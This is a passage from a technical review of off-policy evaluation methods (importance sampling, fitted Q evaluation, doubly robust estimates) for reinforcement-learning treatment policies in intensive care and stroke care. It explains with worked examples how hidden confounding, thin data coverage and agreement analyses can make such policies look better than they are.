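A λ of 0 gives the clinicians' policy and a λ of 1 the original one. They chose the largest λ for which, on separate validation patients, no ratio needed clipping, no patient had more than 10 per cent of the weight, and the ESS was at least 10 per cent of the number of patients at every step.

With these safeguards, the advantage over the doctors fell to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. The smaller difference may be a more accurate estimate, or it may only reflect how much of the doctors' policy was in the mixture. A policy of random vasopressor levels, mixed in the same way, scored exactly the same as the doctors. Unless the choice of level makes no difference to these patients, the mixture was probably too close to the doctors' policy for the evaluation to distinguish good advice from bad.

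### Policies close enough to evaluate

The effective sample sizes in these studies differ greatly, and the size of the dataset explains little of the difference.

| Study | Treatment | Patients or admissions | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pei and colleagues | Fluids and vasopressors, Boston | 500 | 1.9 |
| Lee and colleagues | Sedative, Seoul | 2,531 | 3.3 |
| Lee and colleagues | Sedative, Salzburg | 274 | 8.0 |
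| *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* | Drugs against blood clots after stroke | 44,894 | 93.6 |

*An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* did much better, with an ESS between 705 and 785 on a test set of about 1,000. Earlier attempts with the same data had reached a few hundred at most. Its policies recommend treatments for low blood pressure in intensive care, but only where doctors had given similar patients several reasonable treatments. The final version had a WIS score of −0.30, against −0.67 for current practice.

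In 2018, Gottesman and colleagues recommended restricting the policy to treatments that doctors commonly give and using the records to find out which of those work best. This limits what a policy can achieve, since it can't include a treatment that doctors never tried. But importance sampling couldn't confirm an improvement from such a treatment anyway, because no patients in the records received it.

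## Value models, doubly robust estimates and the ranking of policies

Importance sampling gives a patient little or no weight once a single dose disagrees with the policy. A value model uses more of the record. It predicts the return from each state and treatment, assuming the learned policy makes every later decision. A patient whose doctors followed the policy at midnight and departed from it at 4 a.m. therefore still provides evidence about the midnight decision. The usual way to fit such a model is fitted Q evaluation (FQE).

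### Fitted Q evaluation step by step

Let Q(s, a) be the expected return for a patient in state s who gets treatment a now and the treatments policy π recommends afterwards. Each recorded decision supplies a state s, a treatment a, a reward r and the next state s′. FQE works as follows.

1. Start with a guess, usually Q = 0 everywhere.
2. For every recorded decision, compute a target, r + γQ(s′, π(s′)). If the stay ended there, the target is just r. (For a policy that gives probabilities, average Q(s′, a′) over its treatments a′.)
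3. Fit a regression model that predicts the target from s and a. This model is the new Q.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Each round extends the prediction one decision further ahead, so a stay of 18 decisions needs about 18 rounds.
5. Average Q(s₀, π(s₀)) over the patients' starting states s₀.

Suppose 100 patients have low blood pressure at midnight and the policy gives norepinephrine only while their blood pressure is low. The return is 1 if a patient survives and 0 if the patient dies, without discounting.

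| Time | State | Treatment | Patients | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight | Low pressure | Norepinephrine | 60 | 45 stable at 4 a.m., 15 still low |
| Midnight | Low pressure | None | 40 | 20 stable at 4 a.m., 20 still low |
| 4 a.m. | Stable | None | 50 | 45 survived |
| 4 a.m. | Stable | Norepinephrine | 15 | 12 survived |
| 4 a.m. | Still low | Norepinephrine | 25 | 15 survived |
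| 4 a.m. | Still low | None | 10 | 3 survived |

For the policy's treatments at 4 a.m., the first round estimates a value of 0.9 for stable patients and 0.6 for the others. The second round uses these values to estimate the value of norepinephrine at midnight, which is (45 × 0.9 + 15 × 0.6) / 60 = 0.825. The policy's estimated survival is 82.5 per cent, compared with the 75 per cent that the doctors achieved.

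The figure of 0.9 comes from all 50 stable patients who got no drug at 4 a.m., including some who got none at midnight either. Pooling them lets FQE work with less data, but it assumes that the 4 a.m. state contains everything that matters about the past. That assumption is false here because, for a patient who has been on norepinephrine since midnight, "none" means stopping the drug, which is riskier than never having needed it.

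FQE resembles the algorithms that learn policies, but its target uses the Q of the treatment chosen by one fixed policy. A learning algorithm uses the highest Q among all treatments, so it tends to pick up overestimates. Tang and Wiens found that the learning algorithm's own value estimates ranked policies poorly, with a correlation below 0.3 between the estimated and true rankings.

### Where the value model extrapolates

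The target in step 2 needs a value for the policy's treatment in the next state, whether or not any patient there received it. If none did, a table of counts would have an empty row, but a neural network still returns a number, which it derives from other states and doses.

Suppose that, among patients whose blood pressure is still low, 60 per cent survive on the lowest level of norepinephrine, 65 per cent on the second and 70 per cent on the third, and that nobody received the fourth. A model that continues the trend predicts 75 per cent survival on the fourth level, although a dose that high might cut off the blood supply to the bowel. No patient outcomes are available to correct this prediction, and later rounds of the regression use it to estimate the value of every earlier state that leads there. Tang and Wiens kept their targets within the range of possible returns, but a wrong prediction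 can still fall within that range.

The usual confidence intervals do not account for this error. Pei and colleagues report an FQE value of 0.685, with an interval from 0.676 to 0.695, for their language-model policy, which picks the best of eight suggested doses. When the fitted models are held fixed, each test patient affects the FQE estimate only through their starting state. The interval therefore reflects variation in how ill patients were on arrival, not whether the model predicts their outcomes correctly.

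One policy in the study has a value that anyone can check. The doctors' value is the average return of their own patients, and Pei and colleagues give enough figures to approximate it. With 84.8 per cent survival, an average of 9.6 decisions and a discount factor of 0.99, it must be at least 0.61, and it is about 0.64 if the patients who died stayed as long as the rest. FQE put it at 0.567, with an interval from 0.553 to 0.581. (Part of the gap may arise because FQE evaluated a fitted imitation of the doctors.)

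An error of about 0.07 is more than half of the 0.118 advantage that FQE estimates for the best-of-eight policy over the doctors. The advantage would stay the same if FQE underestimated both policies equally, but there is no way to check that from the records.

### The doubly robust correction

A doubly robust estimate starts from the value model's prediction and corrects it with importance weights:

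V(DR) = (1/n) Σᵢ V(sᵢ,₀) + (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ wᵢ,ₜ [rᵢ,ₜ + γV(sᵢ,ₜ₊₁) − Q(sᵢ,ₜ, aᵢ,ₜ)]

V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the policy's treatments, and wᵢ,ₜ is patient i's weight up to decision t. The first sum is the FQE estimate. The term in square brackets measures how much better or worse the patient did over one step than the model predicted.

If the value model is right, the bracketed terms average zero in every state, so multiplying them by wrong weights adds no bias. If the weights are right, the errors in V and Q cancel from one step to the next, leaving the per-decision importance sampling estimate.

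In this example, a policy would give a drug to every one of 100 similar patients, who each face one treatment decision. Doctors gave it to 40 of them, and 32 of those survived. We assume that the same share of the others, 80 per cent, would survive if given the drug. A value model that predicts 60 per cent survival with the drug predicts 24 survivors among the 40, 8 fewer than the actual number.

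| Predicted survival with the drug | Estimated chance that doctors give it | Weight | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (wrong) | 0.4 (right) | 2.5 | 0.6 + 2.5 × 8/100 = 0.8 |
| 0.8 (right) | 0.1 (wrong) | 10 | 0.8 + 10 × 0/100 = 0.8 |
| 0.6 (wrong) | 0.1 (wrong) | 10 | 0.6 + 10 × 8/100 = 1.4 |

When both the value model and the weights are wrong, the estimate is 140 per cent survival, which is further from the truth than the estimate from the bad value model alone. Dividing by the sum of the weights would correct this example, because the weights are wrong by the same factor for every patient, but it would not correct errors that vary between patients.

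A doubly robust estimate remains reliable if either the value model or the estimate of the clinicians' policy is wrong, but not if both are. When the estimate of the clinicians' policy is correct and that policy covers the learned policy's treatments, the doubly robust estimate is unbiased with any value model fitted to other patients. The weighted version, which most medical studies use, is only guaranteed to have an error that disappears as the number of patients grows.

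### Why both components fail together

In clinical records, the two components of a doubly robust estimate tend to be wrong about the same patients, so they don't give the two independent chances of being right that the name suggests.

One reason is that few patients received some of the treatments the policy recommends. If doctors gave a dose to 1 per cent of patients in some state and the model of doctors' choices estimates 2 per cent, the weight is half what it should be. There are also hardly any patients on that dose for fitting the value model. Both the weights and the value model are therefore least reliable where the policy departs from ordinary care.

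Missing information also harms both the model of the clinicians' policy and the value model. Sepsis guidelines tell doctors to raise the vasopressor dose when blood pressure is low, but doctors often stop the drug when a patient moves to comfort care. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that the records have no label to distinguish these patients. The model of the clinicians' policy then assigns a real chance of stopping the drug to patients whose doctors would never have considered it. The value model attributes deaths to stopping the drug when the decision to move to comfort care explains them.

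The results of Pei and colleagues show how far the two methods can diverge. Returns in their study can only lie between −1 and 1.

| Policy | Doubly robust | FQE |
|---|---|---|
| Value network alone, softened | 1.136 | 0.617 |
| Best of eight, without the disagreement filter | 1.022 | 0.678 |
| Best of eight | 0.881 | 0.685 |
| Doctors (estimated policy) | 0.667 | 0.567 |
| Language model without training on doctors' doses | 0.181 | 0.308 |
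| Language model trained on doctors' doses | −0.108 | 0.583 |
| Network in the style of the AI Clinician | −0.517 | 0.646 |
| Random doses | −1.498 | 0.395 |

Three of the doubly robust estimates are impossible, including the two highest. The network in the style of the AI Clinician ranks seventh of eight by one method and third by the other. FQE also gives random doses a higher estimated value than the language model that had no training on doctors' decisions. That may be correct, but it gives little confidence in FQE or the language model.

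Pei and colleagues treat agreement between the methods as more informative than either result alone, because importance weights and regression fail in different ways. This is reasonable up to a point, but the doubly robust estimate starts from the same FQE predictions. An error in those predictions can push both results the same way when the weights are too concentrated to correct it, as they probably were for the best-of-eight policy, whose effective sample size was 1.9.

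Other recent work has the same limitation. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports simulated rollouts, FQE, weighted importance sampling and a weighted doubly robust estimate to "triangulate" a policy's value. The doubly robust estimate combines FQE with the importance sampling weights, so it adds little independent evidence. All four estimates also depend on the same processed records. Disagreement among them is more informative than agreement, because it means that at least one estimate is wrong. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* found substantial variability in its importance sampling and FQE results, with overlapping intervals across methods.

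### Estimating, ranking and setting a lower bound

Researchers use these estimates for three purposes, and a method can be good for one and useless for another.

An estimate of a policy's value must be close to the true value. A hospital that wants to know whether a policy would lower mortality from 16 to 14 per cent needs an estimate with an error well below two percentage points.

Ranking candidate policies requires less accuracy than estimating the value of each one. An estimator that understates every policy's value by 20 points still puts the policies in the right order. But an estimator with an average error of two points can't reliably order policies that differ by one. Ranking also doesn't show whether any candidate is better than the doctors, because one will come top even if all of them are worse.

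Researchers use a lower bound for a different decision, whether to test a policy on patients. They calculate a number L from the data, using a method that puts L below the policy's true value in at least 95 per cent of datasets. If L exceeds the value of the doctors' treatment decisions, they have an argument for testing the policy. L may be far below the true value as long as the method meets the 95 per cent requirement.

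Valid bounds are expensive. Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest tool, assumes only that patients are independent and that the weighted returns lie between 0 and some maximum b. It gives

L = average − b √(ln 20 / 2n)

For survival returns of 0 or 1 without weights, b is 1, and about 1,700 patients are enough to reduce the margin to three percentage points. With importance weights, b is the largest possible weight. A maximum of 100 over 18 decisions is optimistic, since it requires doctors to choose the recommended treatment at least 77 per cent of the time at every decision. Even then, the same margin would require about 17 million patients. Sharper inequalities that use the observed spread of the data require fewer patients, but a large maximum weight still increases the number.

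Most medical studies therefore use the lower end of a bootstrap interval, which has no such guarantee. By that standard, the best-of-eight policy would qualify for a test despite its tiny effective sample size, because the lower end of its doubly robust interval (0.762) is above the upper end of the doctors' interval (0.691).

Choosing the best of many candidates, as the AI Clinician team did with its 500 policies, makes the lower bound even less reliable. If a team scored 500 equally good policies on independent data, about 25 of the valid 95 per cent lower bounds would be above the policies' true value. The policy with the highest bound would be one of those 25, so the team would need to calculate a new bound for it using data from other patients.

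### Tests with a known answer

Finding out how well these methods work requires a setting where someone can also run the policy. Tang and Wiens tested them in 2021 on a version of Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator, in which a policy can give or withhold antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation.

They generated ten pairs of training and validation datasets, each with 10,000 simulated patients whose treatments were assigned at random. On each training set they learned 96 policies, varying the size of the neural network, the learning rate and the length of training. They scored every policy on the validation patients and compared each score with the policy's true value, which they could calculate exactly from the simulator.

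| Method | Rank correlation with true value |
|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Learned simulator | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust, using FQE | 0.64 |

A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking. The learned simulator shows how ranking differs from estimating, because it scored nearly every policy close to zero but still ranked them moderately well. The doubly robust method did worse than either of the methods it combines. The true value of its top-ranked policy was sometimes more than 0.5 below that of the best policy, on a scale from −1 for death to 1 for survival. Ignoring discounting, a difference of 0.5 means about 25 extra deaths per hundred patients.

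All the methods usually ranked a policy close to the best among their top five. That is useful if a team can examine five policies by other means.

FQE is also slow, because every candidate needs its own series of regressions, whereas importance sampling needs only one model of the doctors' decisions. Tang and Wiens suggest using importance sampling to cut the candidates from 96 to 24, then FQE to choose among those. This worked about as well as running FQE on all 96, except with as few as 500 validation patients, when importance sampling was too noisy to select the 24 reliably.

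Random treatment made the task much easier than it is with hospital records, because every kind of patient received every treatment. Replacing random treatment with a nearly optimal policy that included little experimentation made the choices slightly worse. The simulated data also had no missing values or measurement noise.

General-purpose benchmarks from the same period had similar results. Tang and Wiens cite two, one by Voloshin and colleagues (2019), often called the Caltech benchmark, and one by Fu and colleagues (2021). In both, hybrid methods such as the doubly robust estimate could be less accurate than expected. Fu and colleagues used control tasks such as simulated robots, where FQE gave the most consistent results and the performance of other methods depended on the task.

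*EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, 2024) tested evaluation methods on invented diseases. Each disease has hidden stages, 16 possible treatments and symptoms that only partly reveal the stage. The data came from a simulated trial that assigned treatments at random, favouring those with better expected results. For each of eight diseases, the researchers used the methods to score learned policies on data from 131,072 simulated patients, about 46 times as many as the largest real trial of this design had enrolled. They then ran the policies on 1,000 new simulated patients.

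The table gives the typical error of each estimate for three kinds of policy. For scale, the first row shows the true average returns for one of the eight diseases.

| | Imitation of the data | Learning combined with imitation | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| True return, one disease | 24 | 71 | 79 |
| Error of importance sampling | 2.3 | 81.0 | 37.7 |
| Error of weighted importance sampling | 2.3 | 36.2 | 10.7 |
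| Error of per-decision importance sampling | 2.3 | 112.8 | 56.0 |
| Error of weighted per-decision version | 6.7 | 46.3 | 46.9 |
| Error of a regression on returns | 12.3 | 50.6 | 106.4 |

The estimates were good for policies close to the one that produced the data and poor for most others. Hargrave and colleagues conclude that these methods cannot be trusted to predict performance in long-term care, and they expect prediction to be harder in real hospitals.

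That conclusion is fair for estimating values, but the study gives less evidence about ranking, because it reports errors and not whether the methods put policies in the right order. With an error of about 11, weighted importance sampling could tell conservative Q-learning (a return of 79) from imitation (24), but not from an ordinary deep Q-network (77). The study also left out FQE and doubly robust estimates, so it doesn't contradict what Tang and Wiens found about FQE.

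However, FQE ranked policies well in the sepsis simulator when the records had correct states and decision times. There is no reason to expect it to rank them well when these are wrong, and in the diabetes experiment by Frost and colleagues, FQE badly overrated policies learned from binned records.

### When random policies win

Nobody knows which policy is best on real records, but researchers can check an evaluation method by including a policy that should score poorly, such as a random one. *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis patients from the Boston database. Random policies scored higher than the learned ones under some combinations of evaluation method and reward.

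A policy that picks uniformly at random from the 25 dose combinations gives a vasopressor at 80 per cent of decisions, whether or not the patient is in shock. If it scores higher than a learned policy, either the learned policy is remarkably bad or the evaluation can't distinguish the two. The latter is more likely if changing the evaluation method reverses the result.

Luo and colleagues attribute part of the problem to inconsistent methods. The AI Clinician team used weighted importance sampling, others used variants of the doubly robust estimate, and a third group relied on value models alone. Rewards also differed, with some teams scoring only survival and others adding points for improved organ function, so each team could report progress by its own measure.

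Methods with the same name may estimate different quantities. The "direct method", as Luo and colleagues define it, uses a value model of the doctors' policy, so it predicts the result of following the learned policy for one decision and the doctors' policy afterwards. In the norepinephrine example above, this would give about 79 per cent survival, whereas FQE gave 82.5 per cent for following the learned policy throughout.

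Including random, imitation and no-treatment policies in every evaluation takes little extra work. An implausible ranking of these baselines is a good reason to disregard the estimate for the learned policy, although a sensible ranking doesn't validate that estimate.

### A pipeline that defers to the doctors

Newer work tries to avoid the hardest evaluations by producing policies that the records can support. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Wiens and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure called PROP-RL and applies it to loop diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid through the kidneys, in patients who needed oxygen on admission to a Michigan hospital. The policy makes one yes-or-no decision a day for up to eight days, so it can differ from doctors' decisions in far fewer ways than a sepsis policy that chooses among 25 doses every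 four hours.

The researchers developed the policy on 29,765 hospital stays from 2015 to 2018 and kept 6,805 from 2019 for the final test. They split the development data into training and validation patients in ten ways and chose settings that did well across the splits, which made them less likely to pick settings that had done well by luck. The settings included how the program grouped patients into states, which most earlier studies had fixed in advance.

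The policy could also defer, copying the doctors' pattern wherever the estimated benefit of one choice over the other was small. Of the final 60 states, it deferred in 36 and recommended the doctors' majority choice in 22. In the other two, it opposed the majority, always recommending a diuretic where doctors gave one about a third of the time.

| | All 2019 stays | Stays that included either of the two states |
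|---|---|---|
| Number of stays | 6,805 | 2,152 |
| Effective sample size | 3,168 | 550 |
| Mortality under doctors | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| Estimated mortality under the policy | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Estimated reduction, in percentage points | 0.52 (−0.03 to 1.05) | 1.58 (0.38 to 2.75) |

These effective sample sizes are hundreds of times larger than those in the sepsis study by Pei and colleagues, and the estimated benefit is small enough to be believable. The two columns are also consistent with each other. A reduction of 1.58 points in 32 per cent of the stays amounts to 0.50 points overall, so nearly all of the estimated benefit comes from the two states.

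The evidence for that benefit is modest. The interval for all stays includes zero, although a one-sided test gave p = 0.03. In the smaller group, a mortality of 2.2 per cent with an effective sample size of 550 corresponds to about 12 deaths.

The paper's estimate of mortality under the doctors' policy matched the recorded 6.2 per cent because the policy was evaluated against itself. This gives every patient a weight of 1, as the effective sample size of 6,805 out of 6,805 confirms, so the estimate is just the recorded average. Wiens and colleagues take the match as a sign that their states captured the doctors' behaviour, but this check could not have failed. Pei and colleagues also obtained a full effective sample size for their doctors' policy and correctly say that it does not validate the model.

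When the researchers removed deferral from the procedure, no policy reached an effective sample size of even 10 per cent of the validation patients, so they could not evaluate any of them. When they kept deferral but used only one way of defining the states, the worst result across the splits showed no improvement on the doctors. Much of a learned policy's apparent quality can therefore depend on choices that papers often mention only briefly.

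Wiens and colleagues used weighted importance sampling alone to select the policy, then found similar improvements with FQE, a learned simulator and a doubly robust estimate. None of the four methods can show why doctors so often withheld diuretics in the two states. Patients there were older than average and had mildly impaired kidneys, which diuretics can make worse. If doctors gave the drug mainly to those who seemed able to tolerate it, the treated patients would have done better anyway, and their better outcomes would have appeared in all four estimates as a benefit of the diuretic.

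## Hidden confounding, thin coverage and the checks for them

An invented example shows that hidden confounding, the possible flaw in the diuretic result, can cause a large error even when the usual diagnostics look good.

### An unrecorded illness that reverses the result

Suppose 2,000 patients look identical in the records, but half of them have a severe illness that doctors can see and the records don't show. Treatment lowers mortality from 60 to 50 per cent in the severely ill and from 10 to 5 per cent in the others. Doctors treat 90 per cent of the severely ill and 10 per cent of the others.

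| | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 900 | 450 | 100 | 60 |
| Others | 100 | 5 | 900 | 90 |
| All, as the records show them | 1,000 | 455 (45.5%) | 1,000 | 150 (15%) |

Treating everyone instead of nobody would lower the death rate from 35 to 27.5 per cent, but in the records treatment appears to triple the risk of death.

Importance sampling gives the same error. Doctors treat half of the patients in the one recorded state, so the estimate of μ is 0.5. For a policy of never treating, each untreated patient has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and each treated patient a weight of 0. The estimated mortality is (2 × 150) / 2,000, or 15 per cent. About 30 per cent of patients died under the doctors' care, so never treating appears to halve deaths, although it would increase them.

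If the records included the illness, the weights would be 1/0.1 = 10 for the severely ill and 1/0.9 = 1.11 for the others. The estimate would then be (10 × 60 + 1.11 × 90) / 2,000, which is the correct 35 per cent.

The diagnostics make the wrong calculation look better than the right one. Both sets of weights average 1, as they should, but the effective sample size is 1,000 with the wrong weights and 360 with the right ones, because the 100 severely ill patients who went untreated have to represent all 1,000 severely ill patients. A value model does no better, predicting 15 per cent mortality without treatment. A doubly robust correction leaves that prediction unchanged because the untreated patients died at exactly that rate.

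### Missing facts in sepsis records

Decisions to stop treatment are an example of a hidden confounder. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) learned a policy that chose among nine combinations of fluid and vasopressor every hour. The policy consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Doctors had given these patients vasopressors only about 40 per cent of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours.

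The researchers changed the learning algorithm, the sampling of the training data and the number of networks that had to agree before the policy gave the drug. The difference between the policy's decisions and the doctors' remained each time, so a quirk of one algorithm is an unlikely explanation. These checks don't address confounding, because every version learned from the same records.

Nanayakkara and colleagues give a likely reason. Families often decide to stop extraordinary measures after talking to the doctor, and the training data did not include those decisions. Their model estimates unmeasured quantities such as the heart's output from blood pressure and heart rate, but it cannot infer a family's decision from vital signs. In the abstract, they nevertheless suggest that these patients could benefit from more frequent vasopressors. If the families' decisions explain the difference,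 more vasopressor would only have prolonged treatment that the families had chosen to end.

Researchers can also lose a recorded confounder when they condense the records into states. Gottesman and colleagues sorted sepsis patients into 100 groups by similarity and learned a policy, then repeated the process from four other random starting points. The new policies matched the first on only 26 per cent of treatment choices. With 200 groups, the match fell to 14 per cent. Agreement this low suggests that the groups did not reliably keep the facts on which treatment should depend, although different policies can be equally good.

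The set of treatments a program can choose from can also distort its policy. When the program could decide only whether to put patients on a ventilator, it did so noticeably more often than doctors. Gottesman and colleagues found that it had learned to identify patients who needed more care but could give them no other treatment. The overuse disappeared once it could also give fluids and vasopressors.

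They also showed how much a policy's estimated value depended on the evaluation method. Their learned policy seemed better than the doctors under a weighted doubly robust estimate, but not under the weighted per-decision estimate, which uses no value model. The patient model alone valued the policy at about 70 on their scale, which would have required the policy to save every patient and cut the average stay by more than half.

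The AI Clinician also drew published criticism from Jeter and colleagues in early 2019. Komorowski and colleagues responded with the figures on rare treatments and simulated death rates given earlier. A hidden confounder could be present without changing any of those figures, so they don't rule one out.

### Agreement analysis and its U-shaped plots

Many studies support a policy with an agreement analysis, which compares patients whose care resembled the policy's advice with patients whose care did not. This analysis is popular partly because it can use nearly every patient, whereas importance sampling discards most of them. However, a patient whose treatment matched the policy at 14 of 18 decisions was not treated according to the policy throughout, so the comparison does not estimate the policy's value.

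It also repeats the error in the invented example. Of the patients whose care matched the never-treat policy, 15 per cent died, compared with 45.5 per cent of the others.

The usual plot puts the difference between the doctor's dose and the policy's on the horizontal axis and mortality on the vertical axis. If mortality is lowest at zero difference and rises on both sides, the plot is U-shaped and seems to show that any departure from the policy raises mortality. The AI Clinician study included such plots.

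A drug that does nothing can produce the same shape. Suppose 1,200 patients are mildly ill, 400 moderately ill and 400 severely ill, with mortality of 5, 20 and 50 per cent whatever the dose. Doctors never give the drug to the mildly ill. Half the moderately ill get none and half get a low dose. A quarter of the severely ill get none, half get a low dose and a quarter get a high dose. Within each severity group, the policy chooses doses in the same proportions as the doctors, but its choice for each patient is independent of the doctor's.

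| Doctor's dose minus the policy's, in levels | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 25 | 200 | 1,550 | 200 | 25 |
| Mortality | 50% | 35% | 11% | 35% | 50% |

A large difference requires a high dose from either the doctor or the policy, and both reserve high doses for the severely ill. Most patients at zero difference are mildly ill, and both chose no drug for them. Comparing patients of equal severity would flatten the curve completely, if the records measured severity well. Even the random-dose policy mentioned earlier produced a U-shape, so this pattern is very weak evidence that a policy is good.

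Deterioration can also cause doctors to depart from the policy. If a patient on a ventilator gets worse on the third day, the doctors try unusual settings, and agreement with the policy falls from then on. A patient who recovers smoothly stays on routine settings that almost any policy would recommend. Analysts who average agreement over the whole stay then treat disagreement that resulted from the deterioration as a cause of it.

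### VentPilot

A recent example is VentPilot, a policy for ventilator settings that a team from Seoul National University Hospital, the Mayo Clinic, Weill Cornell and NYU published in the *Journal of Intensive Care* in October 2026. The team developed it from records of care, taking intensive care doctors' preferences into account. The study included 4,296 adults: 3,002 to develop the policy, 283 to test it in Seoul and 1,011 to test it at the Mayo Clinic.

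The main clinical outcome was ventilator-free days, usually the number of days out of 28 that a patient is alive and off the ventilator, with zero for patients who die. After weighting to adjust for recorded differences between patients, those whose care more closely resembled VentPilot's advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic. VentPilot also scored higher than the doctors in a separate analysis, fitted Q evaluation, which used the study's own reward scale.

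Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) points out that nobody assigned patients to VentPilot's advice. Doctors' settings may have matched the advice more often in patients who were easier to manage, and doctors may have chosen some settings because of changes that the data captured poorly. The article also notes that the larger difference came from the smaller group of patients. It appears on a site run by Azra Bihorac, whose group works on similar methods.

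A moderate imbalance between the groups could produce a 5-day difference. Suppose easy patients average 20 ventilator-free days and difficult ones average 5, whatever the settings. If two-thirds of the high-agreement group and one-third of the low-agreement group are easy patients, the groups average 15 and 10 days. Weighting removes this difference only to the extent that the records show who was easy to manage. The result from the second hospital makes chance a less likely explanation, but the same confounding probably exists there, since doctors everywhere change the settings when a patient struggles. VentPilot's developers acknowledge the limits of retrospective data and call for clinical evaluation.

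An older study provides the same kind of evidence. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control* describes AIVE, a policy for ventilating patients as they wake from general anaesthesia. Outcomes were worse the more the doctors' ventilation differed from AIVE's. But a patient who has trouble breathing on waking needs unusual ventilation and is likely to do worse anyway.

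In 2026, *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* reported that patients with this bowel disease were more likely to stay in remission if their herbal prescriptions matched a learned policy. The authors caution that a match may be a marker of "otherwise better-managed patients" rather than a cause of remission.

### A stroke policy whose advantage faded

In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Kihun Rhee of the South Korean company JLK investigates an apparent improvement that did not hold up. The data came from a registry of 129,033 stroke patients at 20 Korean hospitals, and the main analysis covered 44,894 admissions after a 2018 change in guidelines. The policy chose among six drug strategies, mostly combinations of statins and drugs against blood clots, in the acute phase and again at discharge.

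The reward was based mainly on disability three months later, scored on the modified Rankin Scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Each point changed the reward by 0.167. The effective sample size for importance sampling was only 0.21 per cent of the patients, too small to be useful, so Rhee relied on fitted Q evaluation.

| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|
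| Disability at three months | 0.0069 (0.0001 to 0.014) | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | 0.0101 (0.006 to 0.014) | 0.0002 |
| Disability compared with prediction | 0.0033 (−0.001 to 0.008) | 0.132 |
| Disability and early worsening, both compared with prediction | 0.0025 (−0.002 to 0.007) | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year (35,744 patients) | 0.0133 (0.006 to 0.020) | 0.001 |
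| Disability at one year, compared with prediction | −0.0004 (−0.005 to 0.004) | 0.843 |

For the adjusted rewards, a separate model predicted each patient's disability from 743 facts known before treatment. The policy earned a reward only when the patient's disability was lower than predicted. Rhee argues that raw disability mostly reflects how ill patients were on arrival, so the value model can attribute the effect of severity to treatment. He calls this "reward-embedded confounding".

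The results justify his conclusion that the gain is not robust, but the reason is less certain. A prediction from facts known at admission is the same whichever policy then treats the patient, so subtracting it changes both policies' values equally. A perfect evaluation would therefore give the same gain before and after the subtraction. If the gain shrinks, either the value model made errors related to severity or something else changed.

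The adjusted reward also no longer had separate terms for death and near-complete recovery, and the program learned a new policy from it. The new policy was closer to the doctors' own, with an effective sample size of 2.5 per cent, so it had less room to improve on theirs. The adjustment uses only recorded facts, so it can't remove the effect of a hidden illness.

Other results in the study are also evidence against a real benefit. Rhee tested five families of learning algorithm on a common reward and found no evidence of improvement with any of them. A direct comparison of treatments in 32,583 patients found no significant reduction in further strokes. The gain of 0.0101 equals only 6 per cent of a point on the disability scale, and the study counts a full point as the smallest clinically important difference. The p-values are probably too small, because they come from 15 evaluations that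 reuse the same patients.

Across about 450 training runs, the learning algorithms' own estimates of the gain were between 5 and 131 times as large as the estimates from fitted Q evaluation.

Based on this experience, Rhee offers a checklist that includes fitted Q evaluation, an adequate effective sample size, tests for confounding in both treatment and reward, a comparison with simpler methods and a check of subgroups. He notes that three widely cited studies, including the AI Clinician, did not report fitted Q evaluation. The AI Clinician study can hardly be faulted for this, because it came out in 2018 and the paper usually cited for the method dates from 2019.

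### Covariate balance

Correct importance weights should make patients who received different treatments look alike at the time of the decision. A covariate balance check compares the weighted averages of covariates, which are recorded characteristics such as age or lactate, between treatment groups. In the invented example, the correct weights make the 900 treated patients with severe illness count as 1,000 and the 100 treated patients without it also count as 1,000. They do the same for the untreated patients, so half of each weighted group has severe illness.

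Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied the check to sepsis. They used the AI Clinician's cohort definition, with 25 dose combinations and up to 18 decisions. They estimated the doctors' policy with a machine-learning model, weighted the patients and compared groups that received different sequences of treatment.

The number of groups grows from 25 possible sequences after one decision to 625 after two and 390,625 after four, far more than the number of patients. On the test patients, weighting made the groups more alike for only the first two decisions. When fluid was the only treatment, leaving five possible actions, the improvement lasted for four decisions. After that, weighting made the groups less alike. For long sequences, some calculations produced numbers too large for the computer to store.

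The groups also failed a stricter test, which required a standardised difference below 0.25, but this failure means little. The threshold comes from studies that divide the difference by the standard deviation of the characteristic. Spear and colleagues divided it by the standard error, which allows for unequal variances but produces a test statistic. On that scale, groups drawn from the same population would differ by more than 0.25 about four times in five by chance.

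Spear and colleagues' model of the doctors' choices may explain some of the imbalance. They trained it with extra weight on rare doses, which tends to push the estimated probabilities of those doses above their real frequency, and they chose it by a score that measures correct predictions rather than calibration. The number of patients also matters, because when they cut the training set to the size of the test set, good balance lasted no longer than it did in the test set. They conclude that either existing studies have a high risk of bias or the available balance measures can't assess such long sequences.

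Clipping or normalising the weights, the usual remedies for extreme weights, made the check misleading because balance over the whole stay appeared better than without weighting. After enough decisions, nearly every weight exceeds the clipping limit, so nearly all patients get the same weight and the comparison is effectively unweighted. Normalising has a similar effect when a treatment sequence has only one or two patients, because their weights cancel out. A study that reports good balance after clipping should also show how many weights reached the limit.

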